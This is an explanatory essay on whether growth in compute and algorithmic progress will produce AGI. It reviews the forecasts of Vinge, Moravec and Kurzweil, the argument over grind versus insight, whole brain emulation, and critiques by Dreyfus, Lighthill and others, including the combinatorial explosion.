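# Will hardware and software progress solve AI's hard problems? The expectation and its critics

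## What does the claim say, and what does it leave unstated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of human mental work at human level or better. Forecasts of AGI often rest on the expectation that hardware will get faster, software will improve, and researchers will solve whatever problems remain because they are working on them. Critics reply that this assumes solutions to problems nobody yet knows how to solve.

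In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge observed that computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for some decades. Largely because of that trend, he expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge was more careful than this summary suggests. He allowed that devising the software would probably be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and that thinking machines would then arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He also left open whether anyone can build a machine of human ability at all. But his dates come largely from the trend in hardware, which can't be used to predict how many false starts there will be.

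### Basic terms

AGI has no agreed test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental skills, and proposes measuring this with the test batteries psychologists use on people. The paper also calls the term a constantly moving goalpost. Earlier writers often called AGI simply "AI".

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, though people often use the name loosely for the falling price of computation. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 each year for six decades. At that rate, the same money buys nearly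 sixty times as much compute after ten years. Investment in computing hardware has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 each year over the last decade.

Software also contributes through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers get the same result from less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists several estimates of its speed. In one, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Genewein and colleagues use three times a year as a cautious figure and multiply it by the rates for price (1.5) and investment (2.5) to get 11.25, which they round down to ten. This is the yearly growth factor for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the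 gain from algorithmic progress.

Scaling means making AI systems more capable by increasing compute, data and model size while keeping the basic method the same. For some years this mostly meant larger models and longer initial training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute when the systems are used.

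### Three versions of the argument

The simplest version, the hardware argument, goes like this:

1. Computing power grows at a steady rate and will reach level L by year Y.
2. Once computers reach level L, people will be able to build AGI.
3. Therefore AGI will arrive in about year Y.

Level L often comes from a comparison with the brain. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a study of published forecasts, mention the brain's operations per second and its number of neurons or synapses as typical yardsticks. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected the gap was as large as a factor of ten billion. If compute per dollar grows 1.5 times a year and spending stays flat, closing the smaller gap takes 17 years and closing the larger one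 takes 57. The choice of L can therefore move the date by forty years, even before accounting for software.

Even if everyone agreed on L, hardware of the right power would produce AGI only if somebody also knew what to run on it. The hardware argument therefore needs a further premise, which forecasters often leave out: either AGI requires no new ideas, or any new ideas it requires will turn up by year Y.

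The hardware-and-software argument tries to do better by bringing the improvement of methods into the calculation:

1. Hardware, investment and algorithms improve at measured rates, so effective compute will reach level E by year Y.
2. Present methods, with routine improvement, will yield AGI at level E.
3. Therefore AGI will arrive in about year Y.

This argument is stronger because it no longer takes software for granted. But the measured software trend covers less than its name suggests. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance that some system has already reached, then finding how much less compute later systems need to reach it. The trend therefore shows that known abilities need less compute over time, which is not direct evidence about abilities that no system has had with any amount of compute.

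A defender can reasonably answer that developers use the savings for larger training runs, and that larger runs bring new abilities. But this depends on scaling continuing to work, which is a separate claim with its own evidence. Genewein and colleagues likewise consider the growth of compute fairly tractable to forecast, but its translation into capabilities hard to forecast. They write that scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, have predicted results well over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. The hardware-and-software argument therefore rests on an unstated assumption that future improvements will be of the same sort as those already in the trend, or that any improvement of a new sort will arrive on schedule.

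The effort argument can do without a curve altogether:

1. Problem P stands between present AI systems and AGI.
2. Many capable people with large resources are working on P.
3. Therefore they will solve P, or will solve it by year Y.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the claim in September 2024, as quoted in Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024): "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current systems, trains many-layered neural networks on examples. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was more specific in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him about continual learning, the ability to go on learning lasting skills from experience after deployment. In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or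 two and said that "we, and I imagine others, are working on it".

Premise 2 is true enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports one estimate that AI companies almost double their staff each year, and another that headcount at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT's release. But the conclusion doesn't follow from premise 2 unless P is a problem that more people and money can solve. To support a date, the argument must also assume that they would solve it at a predictable rate.

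The interview does partly fill that gap. One route to continual learning that Amodei described is to let models take in far longer stretches of material at once, which Amodei considers an engineering problem rather than an open research question. This reflects a more general view, held since 2017, that clever new techniques matter little compared with raw compute, plenty of varied data, long training and a few other ingredients. Amodei calls this "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and it comes very close to stating the missing premise outright. The hypothesis may be false, but it is definite enough for critics to test.

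### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala frame the issue as a distinction between grind, which is progress that comes from "lots of hard work and money", and insight, which is progress that needs new and unexpected ideas. Two years later, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, defined grind more precisely as applying work and resources to a problem, confident that these will be enough to reach the goal.

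People are fairly good at predicting grind. Project managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it. This is true even of partly creative work such as video games, whose announced release dates are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, because studios have made games before and know roughly what to expect. Moore's law is the extreme case in both papers. The efforts of many engineers in many fields average out to a fairly regular exponential.

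Forecasters have no such basis for predicting insights. Mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will settle a major conjecture (Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved). AI is harder to predict in one respect, because nobody can list the ideas that AGI might require, whereas a mathematician working on a conjecture knows exactly what is missing. Armstrong and Sotala allow that prediction would be easier if any one of several different insights could lead to AGI on its own, but they want good grounds for assuming this.

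The 2014 paper adds in a footnote that the distinction is one of degree. This matters particularly for the hardware-and-software argument, because better algorithms are ideas that somebody had to think of. Yet Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in efficiency largely to many small changes that add up, and only a small part to breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design that underlies most leading models.

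A stream of ideas can behave like grind. Suppose a goal needs a single idea, which has the same chance of arriving each year until it comes, and the average wait is twenty years. The idea has a 22% chance of arriving within five years and a 14% chance of still being missing after forty. Now suppose the goal needs a hundred smaller ideas, one after another, each with an average wait of a fifth of a year. The average total is still twenty years, but the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) drops from twenty years to two. The forecast for the whole would be decent even though no one could say when any particular idea would come. But this model assumes that forecasters know the average wait, which they don't for an idea that nobody has yet described.

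The answer therefore depends on how much of the remaining progress requires only small ideas of a familiar kind, and how much, if any, requires a large one. Growth in effective compute does not settle how much of each is needed.

Armstrong and Sotala use the label "Moore's law hence AI" for forecasts in which AI arrives when computers reach some key level. They say these are pure grind arguments, which work only when the forecaster has also established that AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often skip this step. They don't dispute the hardware curve itself. When they considered how history might have gone differently, Moore's law seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The weak point is the link from the curve to AGI, which rests on a judgement that the curve's precision does not make more precise. Armstrong and colleagues argued in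 2014 that someone who reads a date off Moore's law is still asking the audience to trust a personal judgement that this much computing power will lead to AI.

A forecaster who doesn't show that AGI can be built without a new idea may still turn out to be right, and a critic who says that AGI does need one must also give a reason. Armstrong and Sotala think that one family of predictions makes the case for grind convincingly. These predictions are about whole brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain in detail and simulate the scan on a computer, and that plan spells out the work to do. Forecasts that rely on scaling have to support the premise that no new idea is needed in some other way, most obviously by pointing to obstacles that more compute has already cleared.

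### Whether, how and when

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether AGI is possible, whether present methods lead to it, and when it will come. Someone can accept that AGI is possible and still doubt the methods or the date.

The physicist David Deutsch, for example, argues in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that physical objects do, and brains are physical objects. He also argues that the field had made no progress in six decades and would make none without a philosophical advance, an account of how minds create new explanations. He wrote this before today's language models, and his theory of knowledge is contentious, but the two views are consistent. They also do not imply a long wait, because Deutsch thought it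 plausible that "just a single idea" stood in the way, and that idea could come next year or next century.

Milder versions of this position are common. When Altman promised to solve the remaining problems, Axios noted that a significant number of technical experts expected OpenAI's approach to fall short on its own and thought that building AGI would require other kinds of machine learning. These experts doubt the method, so citing the brain as proof that intelligence is physically possible doesn't address their objection. The opposite mistake is to treat a string of missed forecasts as evidence that nobody can build AGI, when it is mainly evidence against the forecasting methods.

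A forecaster can be much more confident about a long deadline than a short one. In the interview with Patel, Amodei gave 90% odds that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He claimed only a hunch, at about even odds, that it would arrive within one to three years.

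## Why did researchers expect faster computers to produce general intelligence?

The hardware argument depends on the right programs turning up once machines are fast enough. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), then a student at Stanford, gave a reason to expect this. He blamed AI's slow progress on computers that were about a million times too weak. He argued that researchers were looking for efficient methods, even where nobody had evidence that such methods existed, when an inefficient method on a far more powerful machine might have worked. He compared this with early aviation, writing that "with enough power anything will fly". Birds had shown that flight was possible, but a craft with too little power for its weight barely flies, and the finer points of aerodynamics are easiest to work out after some experience with bad aeroplanes.

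The figure of a million came from comparing people with the PDP-10, a standard machine in AI laboratories. Moravec estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations on a million-point image every second, while a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one such operation. A separate calculation, based on how often neurons can switch on and off, put the computing power of the whole nervous system at about a million times that of the PDP-10. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain.

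Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under McCarthy's initials later that month, says that the shortest path to AI may well include a million times more power, but that the ideas of the day were not guaranteed to be enough even with a billion times more. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. The note calls this "simply false" and argues that if he knew a method that worked, he could have shown it running slowly on a PDP-10. By Moravec's own figures, that computer could do all the processing for one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

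This is a good objection to the claim that the methods were known. It is a weaker objection to Moravec's other claim, that fast machines help people find methods, because a researcher who waits two days for each result can't try a thousand variations.

### The 1998 estimate

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) redid the calculation more carefully in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He started from the retina because biologists understood it well and robot builders had written programs that did a similar job. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

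1. The retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.
4. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

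The fourth step is the most likely to be wrong. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others raised objections, and Moravec replied there. Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, is a fair sample of the brain. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Yet his own rough count of signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex gave 10 billion MIPS. Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. He didn't know whether the retina does more or less computation for its volume than average brain tissue.

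These figures span a factor of 10,000, but if computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by that factor in about twenty years. So people who disagreed widely about the brain could still agree that the hardware would arrive within a few decades.

Moravec estimated when human-like machines would arrive by asking when a $1,000 computer would reach 100 million MIPS, because such machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. Personal computers of the time ran at around 500 MIPS, so they needed nearly eighteen more doublings. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every year in the late 1990s. Moravec's estimate was "before 2030"; continuing each of those rates from 1998 gives roughly 2033, 2024 and 2016.

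His predicted dates had slipped a long way by then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. With computing power doubling every 18 months, that hundredfold increase explains a delay of about ten years, but his date moved back by more than forty. Much of the remaining delay came from lower expectations of funding. He first imagined a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, then a single supercomputer, and finally a home computer, as it became clear that nobody would pay for the first two.

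### Why the software was supposed to follow

Moravec argued that AI had disappointed people for so long because its programs ran on computers that were not getting faster. From 1960 to 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the machine behind a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. As funding fell and the number of research groups rose, laboratories used better technology to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. On this account, AI had hardly begun to benefit from Moore's law. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, and computers began to read print, take dictation and drive vans across country.

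He also described how extra computing power changes programs, which is the best part of the case because it explains what the power was for. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code that experts had tuned by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses with many adjustable parameters, and an automatic learning procedure set those parameters better than an overworked programmer could. For example, the good programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

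Hanson objected that Moravec's evidence came from vision, speech, handwriting and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought speed was the obstacle there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, so progress on the first group is weak evidence about the second. Moravec replied that this division was a "giant mistake", since most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous knowledge.

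Hanson also asked whether, if computing power is what matters, a funder should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec responded with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100 MIPS workstation, computing power per dollar doubles yearly, and AI needs 100 million MIPS. The hardware is then ready in year 20. Dismissing half of the researchers and doubling the power of the others' computers brings this forward to year 19, and keeping only ten researchers brings it forward to year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time. He wrote that a lot of contributions depend on luck, so enough people have to be trying.

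Even Moravec's model requires somebody to make the discoveries, and Hanson pointed out that it gives no figure for how many trials this takes. Moravec's only bound came from evolution, which he thought had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", failures included. No research programme could run that many. He relied on engineers having already done much of the work and being able to copy from biology now and then. These hopes are reasonable, but neither gives a rate of progress, and without a rate, the date projected for the hardware is only the earliest date at which cheap AI could arrive.

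Moravec seems to have accepted something like this. In *Rise of the Robots*, a popular article, he expected machines with this much power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the date he gave for the hardware.

### Deep Blue

Chess was Moravec's best supporting case, because computer companies had lent chess programmers their largest machines during the decades when the rest of AI was limited to 1 MIPS. If a lack of computing power held AI back, chess should have advanced while other fields stalled, and it did. Chess programs rose from a beginner's rating in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match. Moravec credited this progress to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endgames, careful tuning and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

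Deep Blue used 256 special chips to examine 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine. That is one-thirtieth of the computing power Moravec had estimated for the brain from the retina. He found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and concluded that the match supported the estimate.

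Deep Blue's win only weakly supports Moravec's argument, because he had no separate measurement of how efficiently a grandmaster's brain plays chess. If Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the power, he could have said just as plausibly that the efficiency was one three-hundredth. The match does show that brute force can replace human judgement in at least one activity that people had regarded as a mark of intelligence.

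But chess suits brute force unusually well. The rules list every legal move, both players see the whole board, and the game ends in a definite result. A program can try a move, try each reply, continue for several turns, score the positions it reaches and choose the move with the best prospects. Deep Blue looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). Somebody who has to calm an angry customer or decide which experiment to run has no such list of moves and no agreed way to score the outcome, so faster search doesn't help until a person or a learning procedure supplies them. Włodzisław Duch made a similar point in his comment on the 1998 paper, writing that the proper structure is fairly simple for chess, much harder for the board game Go, and harder still for everyday thinking. Deep Blue's speed didn't carry over to other tasks either, and Moravec rated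 the machine at about 1,000 MIPS away from chess.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil saw the trend in computing as part of a broader pattern. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. In his account, each technology eventually reaches its limits and a new one takes over. Integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, were the fifth such technology in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, to continue the trend.

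*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets this out in equations. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), so V = c₁W, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = c₂V. Combining the equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which means that W grows exponentially. He then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise over time, and calls the result double exponential growth.

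The equations don't produce a date by themselves. For that, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the price and speed of twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for a $1,000 machine in 2000 and about 10^16 in 2023. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He therefore expected a $1,000 machine to match the brain in about 2023. By 2005 he had halved the estimate, but the date stayed the same. According to the appendix, simulating every neuron in detail might take 10^19 calculations a second, a thousand times more, which on this curve would delay the date by only about eight years.

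Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, but both men predicted that computers would match it in the 2020s. Their dates agreed because Kurzweil assumed that the price of computing would fall faster.

Ray Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for general intelligence. He thought the software would come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, which he expected to become easy because scanners were also improving exponentially. (Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later objected to this step.) In an essay on the website Edge, he estimated that the productivity of programmers doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles every year. Over twenty years, programmers would become ten times as productive and processors would improve a millionfold, so the more predictable hardware trend is a poor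 guide to progress in software. Even so, he has kept to definite dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his repeated claim that an AI will do everything a human can by 2029, and his date of 2045 for the "Singularity", when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who endorsed the law and found none. They also asked whether the pattern would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed complex life by many millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have held back European technology. They therefore treat the universal version of the law as a literary device. The version limited to computing in recent decades holds up about as well as Moore's law did under the same test.

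They then checked Kurzweil's record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009, which they split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed these in random order, making 531 assessments in total, and counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They judged 27% true and 15% weakly true, for a total of 42%. They judged 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify 11%.

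In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) scored 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct, and only three as wrong. The high score comes partly from generous reading. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players on their sleeves. He also counted some predictions as "essentially correct" because he thought they were only a few years from coming true. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives another example. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010, but he apparently meant that small ones would be embedded in other things.

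Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the statements were specific. That's fair, though nobody knows how another informed forecaster would have scored. In *Assessing Kurzweil: The Results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one volunteer noted that some true statements were close to trivial. For instance, Kurzweil wrongly predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but earned a point for adding that local roads would still be conventional. Other readers pointed out that many predictions depended on the same trend, and so would be right or wrong together.

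The score supports Kurzweil's expectation that computing would keep getting cheaper, and suggests he had some skill at predicting how people would use it. It gives less reason to trust his judgement of his own forecasts. It could hardly test whether more powerful hardware would lead to general intelligence, because by his own figures a $1,000 machine with the power of a brain was still fourteen years away in 2009.

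### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation is similar to Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain but more careful, and Armstrong and Sotala singled it out as a convincing case for grind. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that a faithful enough model would behave as the original brain did, even if nobody understood how the brain produces intelligence. Engineers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. A technician could in principle copy a radio in this way without knowing why it plays music. The goal is also well defined, whereas for AI in general, they write, we have no clear measure of how far we are from success.

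The work divides into stages that different specialists can work on separately. They must preserve and slice the tissue, image it, trace each cell through the slices, find the synapses (the junctions between neurons), identify the cell types and estimate the strength of each connection. Then they must simulate the neurons, give the model a body and surroundings, and check that it works.

But several of these stages contain open scientific questions. The most important is how much detail the model needs. *Convergence08* (2008), a blogger's account of a talk by Sandberg, records his remark that memory might depend on chemistry inside cells, perhaps down to individual molecules. If so, the scan would have to capture far more than the wiring, and the computer would have to be far larger. Researchers would also have to work out from preserved tissue how a living cell would have responded to signals.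 They had not settled what would count as a successful copy, or how to tell an error in the scan from an error in the rules.

At the time, researchers had realistic models of only a few small circuits, such as the one that controls a lobster's stomach. Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft and asked for experiments that would reduce its main uncertainties. I think the plan doesn't require a theory of intelligence but still requires discoveries about neurons, and nobody could predict when those would come either. The European Union's Human Brain Project later tried to simulate a brain by a deadline.

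### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's first forecast, made in 1976, was that a million dollars would buy the computing power of a brain by 1986. At the time, he estimated that power at roughly 10^12 operations a second. In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few times as much, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. In 2004, eighteen years late, Virginia Tech beat his forecast price by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10^13 operations a second for about $6 million. Human-level AI did not follow, but this is weak evidence against him because hardly anyone in AI could use such machines. Moravec's own company was building self-steering vehicles with about a billion operations a second, which he compared to the brain of a guppy.

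The 1998 forecast has proved much more accurate. The Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement: How Soon* cites figures on which a personal computer of 2008 roughly matched a tenth of a gram of brain, about one part in 15,000 of the human total. In October 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090 graphics card for about $1,600. It performs around 80 trillion calculations a second at ordinary precision, and well over 100 trillion at the lower precision that is sufficient for neural networks. These calculations are not quite equivalent to Moravec's instructions, but a home computer could perform roughly his 100 trillion a second several years before 2030.

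Kurzweil's date for the hardware was too early. The same card offers about 50 trillion ordinary calculations a second per $1,000, about 1/200 of the 10^16 he expected for 2023. His curve required computing power per dollar to more than double each year by then, while Genewein and colleagues report long-run growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take another thirteen years.

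OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the card went on sale. It could converse, draft essays and write short programs, which no computer of 1998 could do, but it also invented facts and could not be trusted with a long piece of work. It was not AGI, though Moravec hadn't said that AGI would arrive at the same time as the hardware. AI improved greatly as cheap computing approached his figure, which is some evidence for his view, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the computing and how much from new methods developed in the meantime.

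OpenAI trained the model underlying ChatGPT on thousands of processors in a data centre, not on a home computer. Moravec had roughly foreseen this arrangement. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, to do the learning, and each robot to receive a copy of the result. But his estimate from the retina covers only the computing power needed to run a mind that already exists. In her later brain-based forecasts, Ajeya Cotra tries to estimate how much computing it takes to produce one.

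## What did critics say the hardware argument leaves out?

Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted that a fast computer would still need the right software, and both expected people to find it at most a few decades after the hardware arrived. Critics disputed that expectation for several reasons, and some did so before either man had published a predicted date.

### Early success and the distance left

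In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared these predictions with the results. He found that work on games, problem solving and translation had followed the same pattern, with quick success on simple cases and then very little progress. A chess program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but no program could reliably choose the right word from its context.

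The field could be moving forward, as optimists might answer, and still never reach its goal. An anthology of the time defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon, but no tree is tall enough to reach it, and the speed of the climb so far doesn't show how tall the tree is. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that early progress will lead to the goal, and Dreyfus later adopted the name.

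Dreyfus also argued that AI's methods would reach a limit because people use a great deal of information without examining it item by item. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn. A bettor can see that a jockey's quarrel with the horse's owner matters, though no list of relevant facts would have included it. A program would have to either consider every such fact explicitly, which would take forever, or leave some out and occasionally go wrong. Language seemed just as difficult, because the meaning of each word depends on the words around it. A program that had to know the meanings of all the other words before it could interpret any one of them would never be able to begin.

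Dreyfus concluded that natural language, riddles and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns were beyond digital computers, and that they could handle chess and Go only to a small extent. Computers now do all of these things, most of them very well. He wrongly assumed that programmers would have to write down the relevant facts and rules, which nobody does for a trained neural network. A language model turns the words of a passage into lists of numbers and repeatedly adjusts each list using the others, so it can interpret each word without first settling the meaning of the rest.

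In his 1965 argument, Hubert Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", but he thought such a machine could not be digital. He knew that a digital computer can in principle imitate any physical device, but set this aside because solving the equations that describe a brain would take far too long. Engineers instead used drastically simplified networks of artificial neurons, which run on ordinary digital chips. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, distinguished researchers who programmed computers with logic from those who imitated neurons and relied on statistics and learning. Most of the 1965 argument applies only to the programs based on logic.

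The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, now on the website Daily Papert. He accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm existed because he couldn't imagine one. That criticism is right about the claims of impossibility, but it doesn't answer the remark about the tree, which requires only that the optimists have no way to measure how far they still have to go.

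Dreyfus had no such measure either. At the end of the paper's second part, he wrote that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near". By the end of the paper he wrote that it "is near", but the pages in between argue only that a boundary exists, "near or far off". His only evidence for its location was a few disappointing years. Two years later Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, beat him.

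### The combinatorial explosion

Faster hardware can help less than people expect, even with a problem like chess, where a computer has a complete list of legal moves. The applied mathematician James Lighthill explained why in a survey of AI that Britain's Science Research Council had requested as an outsider's view, published as the first part of the *Lighthill Report* (1973). He singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments. The number of ways to combine things grows explosively as the number of things increases. In theorem proving, he wrote, this explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

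Suppose a program plans by checking every possible sequence of actions, with ten options at each step. There are 10 sequences of one step, 100 of two steps and 10^d of d steps. A computer that can check a billion sequences in the time available therefore looks nine steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can check a trillion, and looks twelve steps ahead. In general, with b options at each step, a computer k times faster gains

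extra steps = log k / log b

which is three when k is 1,000 and b is 10. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gain takes fifteen years, so the program gains one step every five years. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and there the same gain adds slightly less than two half-moves.

Deep Blue needed a better search method as well as fast hardware to look fourteen half-moves ahead. With 35 options at each half-move, there are about 4 × 10^21 sequences, and checking them all at 200 million positions a second would take more than 600,000 years. No foreseeable chip could have made this search practical. But a program can get the same result while skipping any line that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, this reduces the count to about twice 35^7, or 130 billion, which takes roughly eleven minutes.

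John McCarthy made much the same reply to Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" was their usual word for a device that reduces it. Lighthill had noticed the heuristics too, but he argued that the good ones contained human knowledge about one particular problem. In chess, people wrote the rules for judging a position, and the computer applied them quickly and reliably. If every new subject needed experts to write its rules, faster computers would not be enough for general intelligence.

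Learned guidance removed much of this difficulty. Suppose a program can tell in advance which two of its ten options deserve attention. By searching a billion sequences, it can then look thirty steps ahead instead of nine, and a computer a thousand times faster adds ten steps instead of three. The AI company DeepMind showed how a program could learn this judgement without human experts. Its program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played against itself, while a neural network learned to estimate which moves were promising and who was winning. In results published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, examined about 60 million, a thousand times as many. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost six.

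Computing power still mattered, since DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips to generate the practice games. But the power went into learning, which improved the program's judgement, and hardly any went into looking further ahead. Lighthill had written that chess programmers did not consider learning programs applicable at the time, which was a fair description in 1972, though learning later proved applicable.

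His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", but American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the late 1990s. He doubted that machine translation would ever be versatile enough to sell. He also reported a general view that the twentieth century would end before anybody built a broadly capable system that learned from a large body of knowledge. That view was correct. He declined to speculate beyond that date.

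McCarthy was also wrong about chess. He expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise the patterns behind chess ideas, and thought that improving the existing search methods would not be enough. In 1983 Belle, a Bell Labs machine with special chess hardware, reached master level mainly by searching fast. Moravec, who put his faith in raw computing power, had been closer to right about chess, even though the combinatorial explosion is real.

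### Software that doesn't keep pace

Lighthill's problem arises even with the best possible software. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained that most software falls far short of that. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described a "reverse Moore's Law" by which programs become slower and more bloated as chips improve. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new one had to run overnight to do the same job, though it was much faster.

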